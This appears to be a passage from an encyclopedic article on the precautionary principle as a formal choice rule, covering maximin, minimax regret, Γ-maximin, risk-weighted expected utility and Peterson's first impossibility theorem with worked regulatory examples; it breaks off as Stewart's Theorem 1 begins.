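# The Precautionary Principle as a Formal Choice Rule, and the Impossibility Theorems Against It

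## Choice rules, likelihood rankings and the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a principle of risk management which holds that a threat of serious harm can justify protective action before scientists have settled whether, or how, the harm would come about. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, dates the principle's rise in international treaties to the 1980s and lists climate change, biodiversity, nuclear energy and drugs among the topics on which people have invoked it. The principle has no generally agreed wording.

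Philosophers have asked whether any wording of the precautionary principle could serve as an exact choice rule. Such a rule takes a set of options, with information about the possible outcomes of each and how likely they are, and returns the option to choose. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no wording could, based on two impossibility theorems. Others have since extended those theorems or argued against them. The dispute is hard to follow without some vocabulary from decision theory, and it starts with the official statements of the principle, which are too imprecise for formal proofs.

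### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) concerns "threats of serious or irreversible damage". In such cases, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. States are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities".

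Principle 15 rules out lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but it allows other reasons. A government that postpones a measure because it costs too much has not breached the principle. Whoever applies the text must also judge whether a measure is cost-effective, which normally takes some estimate of how likely the harm is, and that likelihood is what is in doubt. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard to read the clause as more than a truism. No reasonable rule would demand full certainty before recommending a cost-effective measure, so rules that conflict with one another can all satisfy the clause.

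Six years after Rio, 32 scientists, activists, scholars and treaty negotiators agreed on a stronger statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They held that when an activity threatens people's health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not yet proved some of the causal links. They also placed the burden of proof on the activity's proponent and asked for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, "including no action".

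The Wingspread statement requires action but doesn't specify which action. Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the precautionary principle against three criticisms*, counts bans, moratoria, labelling, pre-market tests and requests for more research as possible precautionary responses, and a regulator assessing a suspect pesticide could cite Wingspread for any of them. He also reports Derek Turner and Lauren Hartzell's complaint that the statement leaves open who pays, what counts as a threat, how much precaution is too much, and what to do when protecting human health conflicts with protecting the environment.

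Ahteensuu replies that other legal principles, such as sustainable development, are no more precise. A legal principle can guide officials by giving them a reason that favours one decision without dictating it. That seems right for law, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to test precaution for consistency, because a reason can't conflict with anything until someone states its weight. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, more bluntly calls the principle "normatively empty" until its advocates commit to a precise version.

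The risk researcher Terje Aven, whose formulation Stefánsson quotes, drops the Rio Declaration's restriction to cost-effective measures. On his version, if an activity could have serious consequences and these are subject to scientific uncertainty, we should either take precautions or not carry out the activity. This rule can conflict with cost-benefit analysis, which makes it worth formalising.

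### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is what someone chooses, a state is a way the world may be, and an outcome is what the act yields in that state. In Boyer-Kassem's running example, act X is to use a pesticide and act Y is not to use it. The possible outcomes are *a* (better crops), *b* (no better crops) and *p* (better crops, plus 1,000 deaths a year in the Netherlands). Two states are enough to connect them:

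| Act | The pesticide is harmless | The pesticide is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| X: use it | *a* | *p* |
| Y: do not use it | *b* | *b* |

Formally, an act is a row of such a table, a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) uses the most general version of this framework and adds that the states may be provisional, unspecific and open to revision.

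Letters from *p* onwards stand for catastrophic outcomes, the ones bad enough to trigger precaution. Peterson calls these outcomes "fatal", but he means only that they fall past a cut-off point on the scale of badness. They need not involve deaths, and the cut-off may be blurry. Stewart cautions that drawing this line in a substantive way already assumes a good deal about how finely people can measure value.

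The dominance condition can be applied using only the table. Under this condition, nobody should prefer one act to another that yields at least as good an outcome in every state. Peterson gives the example of a pill that a patient has already paid for, can't store and knows to be free of side effects. The patient does at least as well by taking it, whether or not it cures the illness. Dominance can't rank the two acts in the pesticide case, because X does better if the pesticide is harmless and Y does better if it is toxic. To get further, the regulator needs some view about which state is more likely.

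### Expected utility, and what to do without probabilities

The standard rule in decision theory assumes a probability for each state and a number, the utility, for how good each outcome is. Each act then gets a probability-weighted average:

$$EU(X)=\sum_{s} P(s)\,u(X(s))$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, and $u(X(s))$ is the utility of the outcome of act X in that state. The rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility, $EU$. Peterson's example is a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of paying 100 dollars and otherwise pays nothing. To someone who values every dollar equally, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 dollars.

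Suppose, for illustration, that the utilities in the pesticide case are 10 for *a*, 0 for *b* and −1,000 for *p*. If the probability of toxicity is 0.005, using the pesticide has an expected utility of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining. If the probability is 0.02, the expected utility is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so abstaining is better. The two options have equal expected utility when the probability is just under one per cent.

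Expected utility therefore does take catastrophe into account, because a sufficiently bad outcome dominates the sum even at a low probability. Defenders of precaution have two other worries. First, the rule weighs catastrophe against everything else, so a large enough ordinary benefit can justify a higher risk of it. Second, the rule requires a probability, so a regulator who can't tell whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.005 or 0.02 can't use it to decide.

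Decision theorists distinguish risk, uncertainty and complete ignorance by how much the regulator knows about the probabilities of outcomes. Under risk, the probabilities are known. Under uncertainty, as Stefánsson uses the term, the regulator doesn't know the probabilities but can judge that at least some possible outcomes are more likely than others. His example is a planner who considers solar geoengineering to reduce global warming. She may have good evidence that it would make a climate catastrophe somewhat less likely, but suspect that such a new intervention would make some unforeseen harm more likely. She can't quantify either change, yet she may still judge that the reduction more than offsets the increase. Under complete ignorance, she couldn't make this comparison. Stefánsson's theorems concern uncertainty and imply nothing about complete ignorance, although he thinks people are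 almost never completely ignorant.

The word "ignorance" has a second use in this literature. Boyer-Kassem cites Andy Stirling and David Gee, who also use it for cases where nobody can list all the possible outcomes, as with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. This is a different problem from knowing the possible outcomes but being unable to say which are likelier.

A likelihood ranking is the formal counterpart of the planner's judgements. Stefánsson asks three things of it:

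- If one event is at least as likely as a second, and the second at least as likely as a third, then the first is at least as likely as the third.
- An impossible event is never likelier than any other event, and it is strictly less likely than a certain one.
- Adding the same event to both sides of a comparison leaves the comparison as it was, provided that event can't occur together with either of the others.

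He does not require the ranking to compare every pair of events, or to be reproducible by any set of numerical probabilities. The conditions still rule out some rankings that people actually make. In the "conjunction fallacy", for instance, people rate two things happening together as likelier than one of the two alone.

Stewart represents an incomplete ranking by a set of probability assignments, all of which the chooser regards as open. One event counts as at least as likely as another only if every assignment in the set gives it at least as high a probability. Suppose one toxicologist puts the probability that the pesticide is toxic at one per cent, another puts it at five, and both put the probability of a drought at three. Then neither toxicity nor drought counts as at least as likely as the other. If both put the probability of a hailstorm at 20 per cent, hail is likelier than toxicity,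 and the regulator can rely on that comparison. If the set contains every possible assignment, hardly any comparisons remain, so the framework covers cases ranging from ordinary probability almost to ignorance.

### Preferences and choice functions

Ranking acts is different from ranking events. A preference is a judgement, here a policy-maker's, that one of two acts is better or that they tie. These preferences form a weak order if they cover every pair of acts, allow ties, and are transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Peterson writes "total order", which, strictly speaking, forbids ties between different acts. Stewart points out that Peterson's proofs use ties, so Peterson must mean a weak order.

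Transitivity matters because without it a decision rule can fail to pick any act. As Stefánsson defines it, a decision rule picks whichever acts on the menu no other act beats, and picks nothing if there are none. Suppose a regulator prefers spraying every field to spraying half of them, spraying half to spraying none, and spraying none to spraying every field. Each option loses to another, so the rule picks nothing.

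A choice function requires less structure than a weak order. It takes a menu of acts and returns the acceptable ones, always at least one, and it need not be based on a ranking. An abstract example from Stewart fits the spraying case. Suppose there are two defensible rankings of the options, one with "full" first, "half" second and "none" third, and the other with the reverse order. An option is acceptable if it comes first in at least one ranking. When all three options are on the menu, "full" and "none" are acceptable but "half" is not. Without "none" on the menu, "half" becomes acceptable alongside "full".

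No weak order could produce that pattern, because if half and full tied in the pair and full was among the best of the three, half would be among the best too. "Acceptable" therefore doesn't mean "at least as good as the rest". This is why Stewart states his versions of the theorems for choice functions, which lets them cover people who think some values have no common scale.

### Rules for acts, for procedure and for belief

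This formal framework applies only if the precautionary principle selects acts, and many of its defenders think it doesn't. Boyer-Kassem distinguishes three readings. As a choice rule, the principle selects one act or policy from several, and in the pesticide example it might recommend Y. As a procedural requirement, it governs how the regulator decides, for instance by requiring her to consider more alternatives, but she may still choose either act. As an epistemic principle, it concerns what to believe when evidence is thin. Peterson himself favours the last reading. In his example, researchers about to give a new drug to volunteers should believe it is dangerous until sound scientific knowledge shows that it is safe.

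The Wingspread Statement contains elements of all three readings. Its call for precautionary measures is about acts, its call for an open process is about procedure, and its burden of proof is at least partly about what to assume in the meantime. The theorems apply only to the part about acts, and Stefánsson sets the other readings aside at the outset.

### Two charges of incoherence

Critics have called the choice rule incoherent in two different senses. Sunstein (2008) argued in *Precautions & nature* that the principle in its strongest forms forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Regulation always creates risks, so a principle that condemns every risk also condemns the steps it demands. In an earlier book, which Ahteensuu quotes, Sunstein gave the example of Zambia, which in 2002 refused thousands of tons of American corn that probably contained some genetically modified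 kernels. The World Health Organization's "conservative scenario" was that at least 35,000 Zambians would starve if the country could not find more corn.

Sunstein does not make this objection to weak versions, among which he includes Rio. Ahteensuu goes further, arguing that paralysis follows only if those applying the principle assume that protective measures are free of risk, then discover that they aren't. Wingspread avoids that mistake by requiring an examination of the alternatives, "including no action". Where a wording does not avoid it, its defenders can add that the protective measure must not itself plausibly impose an unacceptable risk.

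This looks like an adequate answer to Sunstein. But if every option carries some risk of catastrophe, a precautionary rule has to rank options by those risks and favour, say, the act that makes catastrophe less likely. Such a rule does guide choice, but it is also exactly the sort of rule that Peterson formalises.

He charges that such a rule conflicts with other conditions a good choice rule ought to meet. Boyer-Kassem notes that "incoherent" is slightly misleading, since the rule contradicts neither itself nor its own verdicts in other cases. An impossibility theorem takes a list of conditions, each attractive on its own, and derives a contradiction from all of them together. Similarly, a shopper who resolves always to buy the cheapest loaf, always to buy the freshest, and never to buy more than one cannot keep all three resolutions when the cheapest loaf is not the freshest. At least one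 condition must be dropped, but the theorem does not determine which.

Peterson and Stefánsson both direct the argument at a deliberately weak version of the precautionary principle, which they expect every defender of the choice rule to accept. If a stronger principle implies the weak one, rejecting the weak one means rejecting the stronger one too. The strategy is sound as long as that implication holds, but Boyer-Kassem denies that it does.

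Even if the conditions do clash, rejecting precaution requires a judgement that it has the weakest claim among them. Peterson makes this judgement explicitly. He argues that at least one of his four conditions must go, and he gives up precaution because he regards the other three as fundamental to rational choice. Boyer-Kassem would rather drop the condition that lets ordinary benefits offset a risk of catastrophe, which he says Peterson introduced for the sake of the proof. A defender of precaution can also keep every condition but apply precaution in fewer situations. Stefánsson allows for all of these responses to his own results. Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends precaution as a choice rule, told Stefánsson that he reads these results as a guide to which principles of standard decision theory he has to reject.

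## Worst-case rules: maximin, sets of probabilities and risk weights

Some philosophers have proposed existing rules from decision theory that give extra weight to bad outcomes as exact versions of the precautionary principle. Stewart traces maximin, minimax regret and Γ-maximin to the same impulse, which he sums up as "Live to fight another day". The philosopher Lara Buchak has since defended a rule that keeps ordinary probabilities but gives worse outcomes more weight. These rules require different information and can lead to different choices in the same case.

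Suppose a regulator must decide whether to release, restrict or abandon a new technology that may carry a serious hazard. The payoffs are illustrative utilities, with zero representing life without the technology.

| Act | No hazard | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1000 |
| Restrict | 40 | −100 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 |

No act dominates another. If the regulator knew the probability of the hazard, she could maximise expected utility by choosing Release below 6.25%, Restrict between 6.25% and about 28.6%, and Abandon above that.

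### Maximin

Maximin picks the act whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcomes here are −1000, −100 and 0, so maximin picks Abandon. The regulator can apply the rule without probabilities or even numerical values, as long as she can rank the outcomes. That makes it attractive when scientists can describe a catastrophe but can't say how likely it is.

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, took maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and examined how workable and plausible it was. He concluded, among other things, that precaution must apply symmetrically, so that the dangers of a protective measure count too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells his example of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm land animals that drink the water. Some scientists think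 the treatment will work, others think the lake will recover by itself, and others think it will die either way. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst case is −17 with treatment and −12 without it. Maximin therefore requires leaving the lake alone. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice, since the treatment could make things worse than doing nothing would.

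He also found that maximin is sensitive to which scenarios count as possible. Suppose someone suggests that the regulator's technology might one day be the only way to stop an epidemic, and that restricted use would be enough. Abandoning it could then lead to a loss of, say, 500. If the regulator counts this scenario as possible, Abandon's worst outcome becomes worse than Restrict's, and maximin switches to Restrict, however unlikely the epidemic is. Someone has to exclude far-fetched scenarios, but Hansson thought it difficult to find a principled cutoff. He added that people can apply precaution only where they can compare the values of outcomes, and that decisions that are each cautious locally may be incautious overall.

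The usual objection to maximin is that it ignores likelihood and lost benefits. It picks Abandon even if the chance of the hazard is one in a billion, and it would still do so if a safe release were worth a million instead of 100. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) describes a technology that might bring net benefits of 2 billion dollars a year or, at worst, a net loss of 10 million. Maximin recommends a ban, although a society might hardly notice the loss.

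Sunstein also considers a society that follows maximin consistently. It faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many hazards that are bad or extremely bad but never catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. It can eliminate any of these dangers, but at a high price. Under maximin, it must spend its money on the possible catastrophes first, and after eliminating even one, it may have nothing left to prevent the harms that are almost certain to occur.

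Sunstein does reject the famous criticism that only people with infinite risk aversion would choose by maximin, which economists made when the political philosopher John Rawls used the rule to defend his principles of justice. Sunstein answers that this criticism presupposes probabilities, whereas the rule is meant for people who have none. He concedes that the criticism could work when a regulator knows, for instance, that the probability of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, so a defender of maximin needs to say which cases the rule is for.

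### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to do this in a 2006 essay, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, which Sunstein quotes at length. Gardiner starts with a choice between an option that will either pay you 100 dollars or get you shot, and one that will either pay you 50 dollars or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it seems sensible to take the 50-dollar option, as maximin recommends.

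To explain why, Gardiner borrowed Rawls's conditions for using the rule. Rawls never offered maximin as a general guide. As *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* points out, he rejected it for choices with known probabilities. He thought it made most sense when three things were true:

- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only very unreliably.
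- She cares very little about anything she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The acts that maximin rejects have outcomes she can hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that only credible threats count. Under these conditions he would apply maximin, and he calls the result the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. It answers the usual objection that maximin ignores likelihoods and throws away benefits, because here the chooser has no reliable likelihoods and gives up no benefits that matter to her.

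Gardiner's conditions are hard to meet even in the regulator's simple case. An outcome of −1000 may well be unacceptable, but maximin also rejects Restrict, so the conditions require −100 to be unacceptable too. The regulator must also care very little about gaining 40 or 100. If her society could live with −100 and would be glad of 40, the conditions don't support Abandon.

Gardiner thought a reasonable case could be made that these conditions all hold for climate change and for genetically modified crops. The climate's complexity makes probabilities unreliable, warming could be catastrophic, and the costs of stabilising emissions, though large, seemed manageable. He also cited buying insurance as an everyday example.

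Sunstein disputes the claim about costs. A country that followed maximin on climate change would spend enormous sums now and push up energy prices, probably causing more unemployment and poverty, and he finds it implausible that regulators could or should care "very little" about that. He makes a similar argument about artificial intelligence, where eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate large gains in health, safety and money. Aggressive regulation of genetically modified crops might deprive very poor people of a cheap source of nutrition. He adds that these crops now look badly out of date as an example of a case for maximin, and so does nuclear power, the example the social theorist Jon Elster used in 1983. These examples suggest some caution about declaring probabilities unavailable, since later evidence may supply them.

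Probabilities are also missing less often than the principle requires. Sunstein thinks regulators can usually give at least a range, such as above 1% and below 5%, and that complete uncertainty about probabilities is "pretty rare". He thinks regulators may still face it early in a pandemic or with a new technology, and he sees no basis for saying whether the probability of horrific harm from artificial intelligence within 50 years is 10% or 60%.

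Gardiner also requires outcomes to be realistic, but Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made some judgement about its probability. He suggests Gardiner could reply that people may know that a few outcomes are negligibly likely while knowing nothing useful about the rest. This reply seems coherent, but it narrows the principle further.

Buchak (2019) argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that maximin faces a dilemma. If it applies only when the differences between non-disastrous outcomes are small, it doesn't apply to most policy decisions, including those about climate. If it applies more widely, anyone who follows it must ignore differences that matter.

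Gardiner can accept the narrow version, but Sunstein worries that this version is trivial, because nobody would refuse to pay one dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. Triviality would be a reason to doubt that the rule helps regulators much, but precaution could still be a coherent choice rule, since a rule can be exact and correct while applying to few cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, denying that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions even in the central environmental cases. It instead offers a handful of precautionary practices from navigation, which have no common scale of strength.

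Sunstein's own proposal loosens the conditions. Even without probabilities, a regulator can often judge how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much she would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5 and another 15 or −6. Maximin picks the option with −5, but whether that is wise depends on whether the gap between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death or hardly matters. In the regulator's case, moving from Release to Restrict gives up 60 to avoid a further loss of 900, which looks like a good exchange. Moving from Restrict to Abandon gives up 40 to avoid a loss of 100, which is much less clearly worthwhile. Sunstein accepts that no simple rule can settle the hardest cases, so he offers advice on when to use maximin rather than a complete choice rule.

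### Minimax regret

Minimax regret gives forgone benefits some weight. The regret of an act in a state is the difference between what it yields there and what the best act would have yielded. If there is no hazard, the regrets of Release, Restrict and Abandon are 0, 60 and 100. If there is a hazard, they are 1000, 100 and 0. The rule picks the act whose largest regret is smallest, so Restrict and Abandon tie at 100.

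The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred this rule to maximin as a version of precaution because it takes account of lost benefits. In the lake case, it recommends the treatment because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson objected that precaution means avoiding the worst outcomes, and the treatment risks the worst one. Buchak objects that the rule considers only the largest regret for each option.

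Removing an option can also change which of the others are acceptable. If Release is no longer available, the best possible result without a hazard falls from 100 to 40. Abandon's largest regret is now 40, while Restrict's is still 100, so Restrict stops being acceptable. A defender can reply that regret compares an option with the missed alternatives and should change when they do. But this lets someone alter the regulator's decision by adding an option that she will reject anyway.

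### Γ-maximin

Often a regulator knows something about the probability of a hazard without being able to settle on one number. Γ-maximin uses that partial knowledge. It starts from a set of probability assignments of the kind Stewart uses, written Γ. For each act, the regulator works out the expected utility under every assignment in the set and notes the lowest. She then picks the act with the highest of these minimums:

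$$\max_X \; \min_{P\in\Gamma}\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(X(s))$$

Suppose the hazard has a probability somewhere between 1% and 10%.

| Act | Expected utility at 1% | Expected utility at 10% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 89 | −10 | −10 |
| Restrict | 38.6 | 26 | 26 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Γ-maximin picks Restrict. Maximin would still pick Abandon, because it makes no use of the information that the hazard is at most 10% likely.

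The two rules agree when the regulator knows nothing about the probabilities. If Γ contains every possible assignment, including one on which the hazard is certain, the lowest expected utility of each act is the utility of its worst outcome. If Γ contains a single assignment, Γ-maximin is the same as expected utility. Research can therefore change the decision. If new studies lowered the upper limit from 10% to 5%, the lowest expected utility of Release would rise to 45, against 33 for Restrict, and the regulator would release the technology.

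Critics can object that the rule attends only to the most pessimistic assignment. In this example, ranges of 1% to 10% and 0.001% to 10% both lead to Restrict by the same calculation as a known probability of exactly 10%, so the lower limit makes no difference. One adviser can also change the decision. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 30%, a regulator who puts every opinion into the set will abandon the technology, because Restrict's lowest expected utility is then −2.

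The natural reply is to restrict Γ to assignments that the evidence supports, which excludes the expert's 30% if the expert can't justify it. This is reasonable, but the rule is exact only after the regulator has decided how pessimistic an estimate can be and still count as credible. Hansson found a version of this problem with remote scenarios.

A more basic objection is that pessimism about unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion, may not be rational. In the standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg, many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on an urn with an unknown mixture, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single estimate of the unknown mixture can justify both preferences, because if red is less than 50% likely, black is more than 50% likely.

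*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) agrees with Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion had failed to show why ambiguity-averse choices are rational. Nehring proposes that a rational chooser seeks robustness rather than trying to avoid ambiguity. The regulator might defend Restrict on this ground, since its expected utility is well above zero at every probability from 1% to 10%. But Nehring also argues that robust choice depends on context and may legitimately violate standard consistency conditions between choices. Someone who wants a single ranking of acts for every menu will not accept that defence.

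### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's rule gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. She argues that probabilities and utilities don't capture how a person weighs the chance of doing very well against the danger of doing badly. Two people can assign the same probabilities and utilities and still reasonably disagree about whether to take a gamble.

The rule represents this attitude by a risk function $r$, which turns each probability into a weight. It never decreases, and it satisfies $r(0)=0$ and $r(1)=1$. To evaluate an act, list its outcomes from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$. Begin with the utility of the worst outcome, which the act is sure to match or exceed. Then add each possible improvement, weighted by $r$ of the probability of getting at least that much:

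$$REU(X)=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } x_i)\big)\,\big[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big]$$

If $r(p)=p$, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, an uncertain improvement gets less weight than its probability, so Buchak calls the chooser risk-avoidant.

Suppose the regulator knows that the hazard is exactly 5% likely. Expected utility is 45 for Release and 33 for Restrict, so it favors Release. With the squared weights, the 95% chance of the better outcome counts as 0.95² = 0.9025. Release is then worth −1000 + 0.9025 × 1100, or about −7, and Restrict is worth −100 + 0.9025 × 140, or about 26, so the rule picks Restrict. The regulator still believes that the hazard is 5% likely, but the rule gives it the weight that expected utility would give a 9.75% chance.

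Better outcomes still matter under this rule, and large enough benefits can justify a risk. Buchak thinks many risk functions are reasonable, but not all. She considers maximin unreasonable because it puts all the weight on the worst outcome and none on the chance of things going well. She suggests that the limit of reasonable caution may be close to giving the worse half of the outcomes five times as much weight as the better half, though she calls this figure very speculative.

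That limit matters when people choose on behalf of others. Under her Risk Principle, they should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason, unless they know that the person concerned has a different one. Nobody knows the attitudes of future generations, so climate policy should be very cautious. In her simplified example, the chance of warming by six degrees is 5% under an "industrious" policy and 1% under a "precautionary" one. That warming would be worth −10,000 to future people. Without it, they get 500 under the industrious policy and 0 under the precautionary one.

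Expected utility favours the industrious policy, at −25 against −100 for the precautionary policy. Buchak's illustrative function for a cautious person, $r(p)=p^{2.5}$, reverses the ranking, with values of about −764 for the industrious policy and −248 for the precautionary one. The calculation still includes the disadvantages of precaution, so even this cautious person would prefer the industrious policy if its benefit were more than about 1,086 instead of 500.

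Buchak admits that she can't explain why a future person who loses out through too much caution has no complaint, but says the asymmetry fits ordinary practice. A driver who finds that the rear seatbelts are broken needs her passengers' permission before driving them, but she doesn't need their permission to arrive late because she was fixing the belts. The example supports a presumption in favour of caution when caution requires little sacrifice. It is harder to tell from this example whether the presumption survives when future people lose a great deal through caution.

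The main theoretical objection to Buchak's rule is that it permits choices that violate the sure-thing principle, which expected utility obeys. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome shouldn't affect the choice between them. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book, Ahmed notes that most people's choices violate the principle in the Allais paradox, but that how people actually choose may be irrelevant to how they ought to choose.

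The violation can lead the regulator to abandon her own plan. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a safe substitute will appear, in which case society gets 100 whatever she has decided. Otherwise her decision takes effect, with the usual 5% chance of the hazard. Before she knows whether a substitute will appear, Release is worth about 78 with squared weights and Restrict about 76, so she plans to release. If she then learns only that no substitute is coming, and so that her decision will take effect, she is back in the original problem, where the same rule tells her to restrict.

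Buchak holds that people should evaluate whole courses of choice rather than each choice in isolation. A regulator who follows this advice would stick to her original plan and release the technology. She would avoid the reversal, but when the decision arrives she would have to take a gamble that she would have refused under the rule if she had started there. Those who think only future possibilities should count will find this hard to accept.

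### Unknown probabilities or bad outcomes?

Γ-maximin and risk weights both lead to Restrict in the examples above, but for different reasons. Buchak distinguishes these reasons in a later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). Under ambiguity-aversion, the reason to consider the worst case is the lack of sharp probabilities, while under risk-avoidance it is how bad the worst case is, even when the probabilities are sharp. Neither attitude requires considering only the worst case. Behaviour alone may not reveal which attitude someone has, because either can give donors a reason to divide their money between charities, as Buchak shows in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*

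The two come apart when the evidence improves.

| Rule | Hazard between 1% and 10% | Hazard exactly 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Abandon | Abandon |
| Γ-maximin | Restrict | Release |
| Risk weights, $r(p)=p^2$ | needs a single probability | Restrict |
| Expected utility | needs a single probability | Release |

Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, because it correctly identifies the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's defenders. The table gives this some support. If the regulator restricted the technology because an outcome of −1000 would be terrible, learning that its probability is exactly 5% shouldn't remove her reason. But the Rio and Wingspread statements refer specifically to incomplete scientific knowledge, which is closer to ambiguity-aversion. A defender of precaution has to decide whether missing knowledge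 is itself a reason for caution, or whether the statements mention it only to stop people from using it as an excuse for inaction.

Risk weights also seem to require probabilities that regulators often lack. Buchak leaves open how to apply her rule to imprecise probabilities, but she points out that it may not always need an exact figure. With the squared weights, Restrict is the best act at any hazard probability between about 3.2% and 15.5%. A regulator who knows only that the probability lies between 4% and 15% can use the rule without choosing an exact figure. If she knows only that it lies between 1% and 10%, she can't, because Release is best near the bottom of that range.

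Buchak presents her approach as an alternative to the precautionary principle, partly because of Peterson's theorems. She claims that it satisfies the conditions he uses against the principle, provided that the risk function is strictly increasing. With such a function, shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one always improves an act. Maximin does not guarantee this, since cutting the chance of the hazard from 10% to 1% leaves the worst outcome of Release at −1000 and so does not raise its value.

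## Peterson's first theorem: when only the likelihood of catastrophe counts

Maximin, Γ-maximin and risk-weighted expected utility are each complete rules for choosing between acts. Peterson instead looked for a modest consequence that all wordings of the precautionary principle share. He doubted that any one wording would ever be generally accepted, and refuting one would not refute the others.

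Boyer-Kassem quotes Peterson's description of such consequences as "minimal criteria" that advocates of different versions "ought to agree upon". If every version implies some such criterion, M, then a contradiction between M and the conditions on rational choice counts against all of them, including versions that nobody has written down yet. But the general conclusion would not follow if even one recognisably precautionary rule didn't imply M.

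Peterson (2006) considers four candidates for M, labelled PP(α), PP(β), PP(γ) and PP(δ). His first theorem concerns PP(α), and the second concerns the other three. PP(α) is by far the bluntest of the four and has none of the provisos that make PP(δ), the difference version, hard to reject.

### PP(α) and covariance

PP(α) applies to acts that may end in catastrophe. In the wording that Stewart quotes, it has two clauses, which can go by the names of preference and indifference:

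- Preference: if one act is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophic outcome, the chooser should prefer the other act.
- Indifference: if the two acts are equally likely to lead to a catastrophic outcome, they should be "equi-preferred".

Under PP(α), all that matters about such an act is how likely its outcome is to fall past the cut-off for catastrophe. Its ordinary benefits make no difference, and neither does how far past the cut-off the outcome falls.

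The trouble comes from the covariance condition. Peterson explains that, other things equal, "the less likely a bad outcome is to occur, the better". Stewart expresses this as an operation on a table of outcomes. If an act is more likely to yield the worse of two outcomes than the better one, we swap the two outcomes wherever they occur in that act's row and leave the other entries alone. Under covariance, the new act is better than the old one, because the swap only makes the better outcome more likely and the worse one less likely.

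Peterson also assumes dominance and a total order of preferences. By "total order" he must mean a weak order, which allows ties. The indifference clause of PP(α) treats different acts as tied, so a ban on ties would contradict PP(α) even without covariance, and the theorem would be trivial. Peterson's 2007 restatement supports this reading, since it counts two acts as equally preferred when each is at least as preferred as the other, even if they are different acts.

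### Two pesticides

Suppose a regulator must license one of two pesticides, X and Y. Both improve crops, but each could be toxic through one of two mechanisms. Scientists put the probability of mechanism A at 9% and of mechanism B at 1%, and they are sure that the two can't both operate. Outcome *a* has no deaths, *p* has 1,000 deaths a year, and *q* has 10,000. Both *p* and *q* are past the cut-off for catastrophe.

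| Act | Neither mechanism (90%) | Mechanism A (9%) | Mechanism B (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | *a* | *p* | *q* |
| Y | *a* | *q* | *p* |

Each pesticide has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under the indifference clause, the regulator must therefore treat them as equally good.

Covariance applies to Y because Y is more likely to cause 10,000 deaths a year than 1,000. Exchanging *p* and *q* in Y's row gives *a*, *p*, *q*, which is X's row, so X is better than Y. The regulator can't consistently hold both that X is better and that the two are tied.

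Covariance looks clearly right about this case. The expected toll is 0.09 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 190 deaths a year for X and 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.09 × 10,000 = 910 for Y, yet a regulator who followed PP(α) could choose either. Dominance can't break the tie, because X does worse than Y if mechanism B operates.

The example also avoids an objection that Boyer-Kassem raises to Peterson's formal statements and extends to PP(α). He argues that they compare only the most likely catastrophe of each act, when a cautious person would want to count every possible catastrophe. In the example, the most likely catastrophe has a 9% chance under both X and Y, so a regulator who compared only those would declare the same tie and reach the same contradiction.

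### Stewart's Theorem 1

The pesticide argument doesn't use dominance or transitivity, which links at least three acts, and it doesn't require the regulator to compare every pair of acts. Stewart builds his Theorem 1 on this observation. He drops these conditions and replaces preferences with a choice function *C*, which returns the acceptable acts from any menu.

Write $K_X$ for the event that act X ends in catastrophe. For acts that may end in catastrophe, his version of PP(α) is:

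- If $K_X$ is more likely than $K_Y$, then $C(\{X,Y\})=\{Y\}$.
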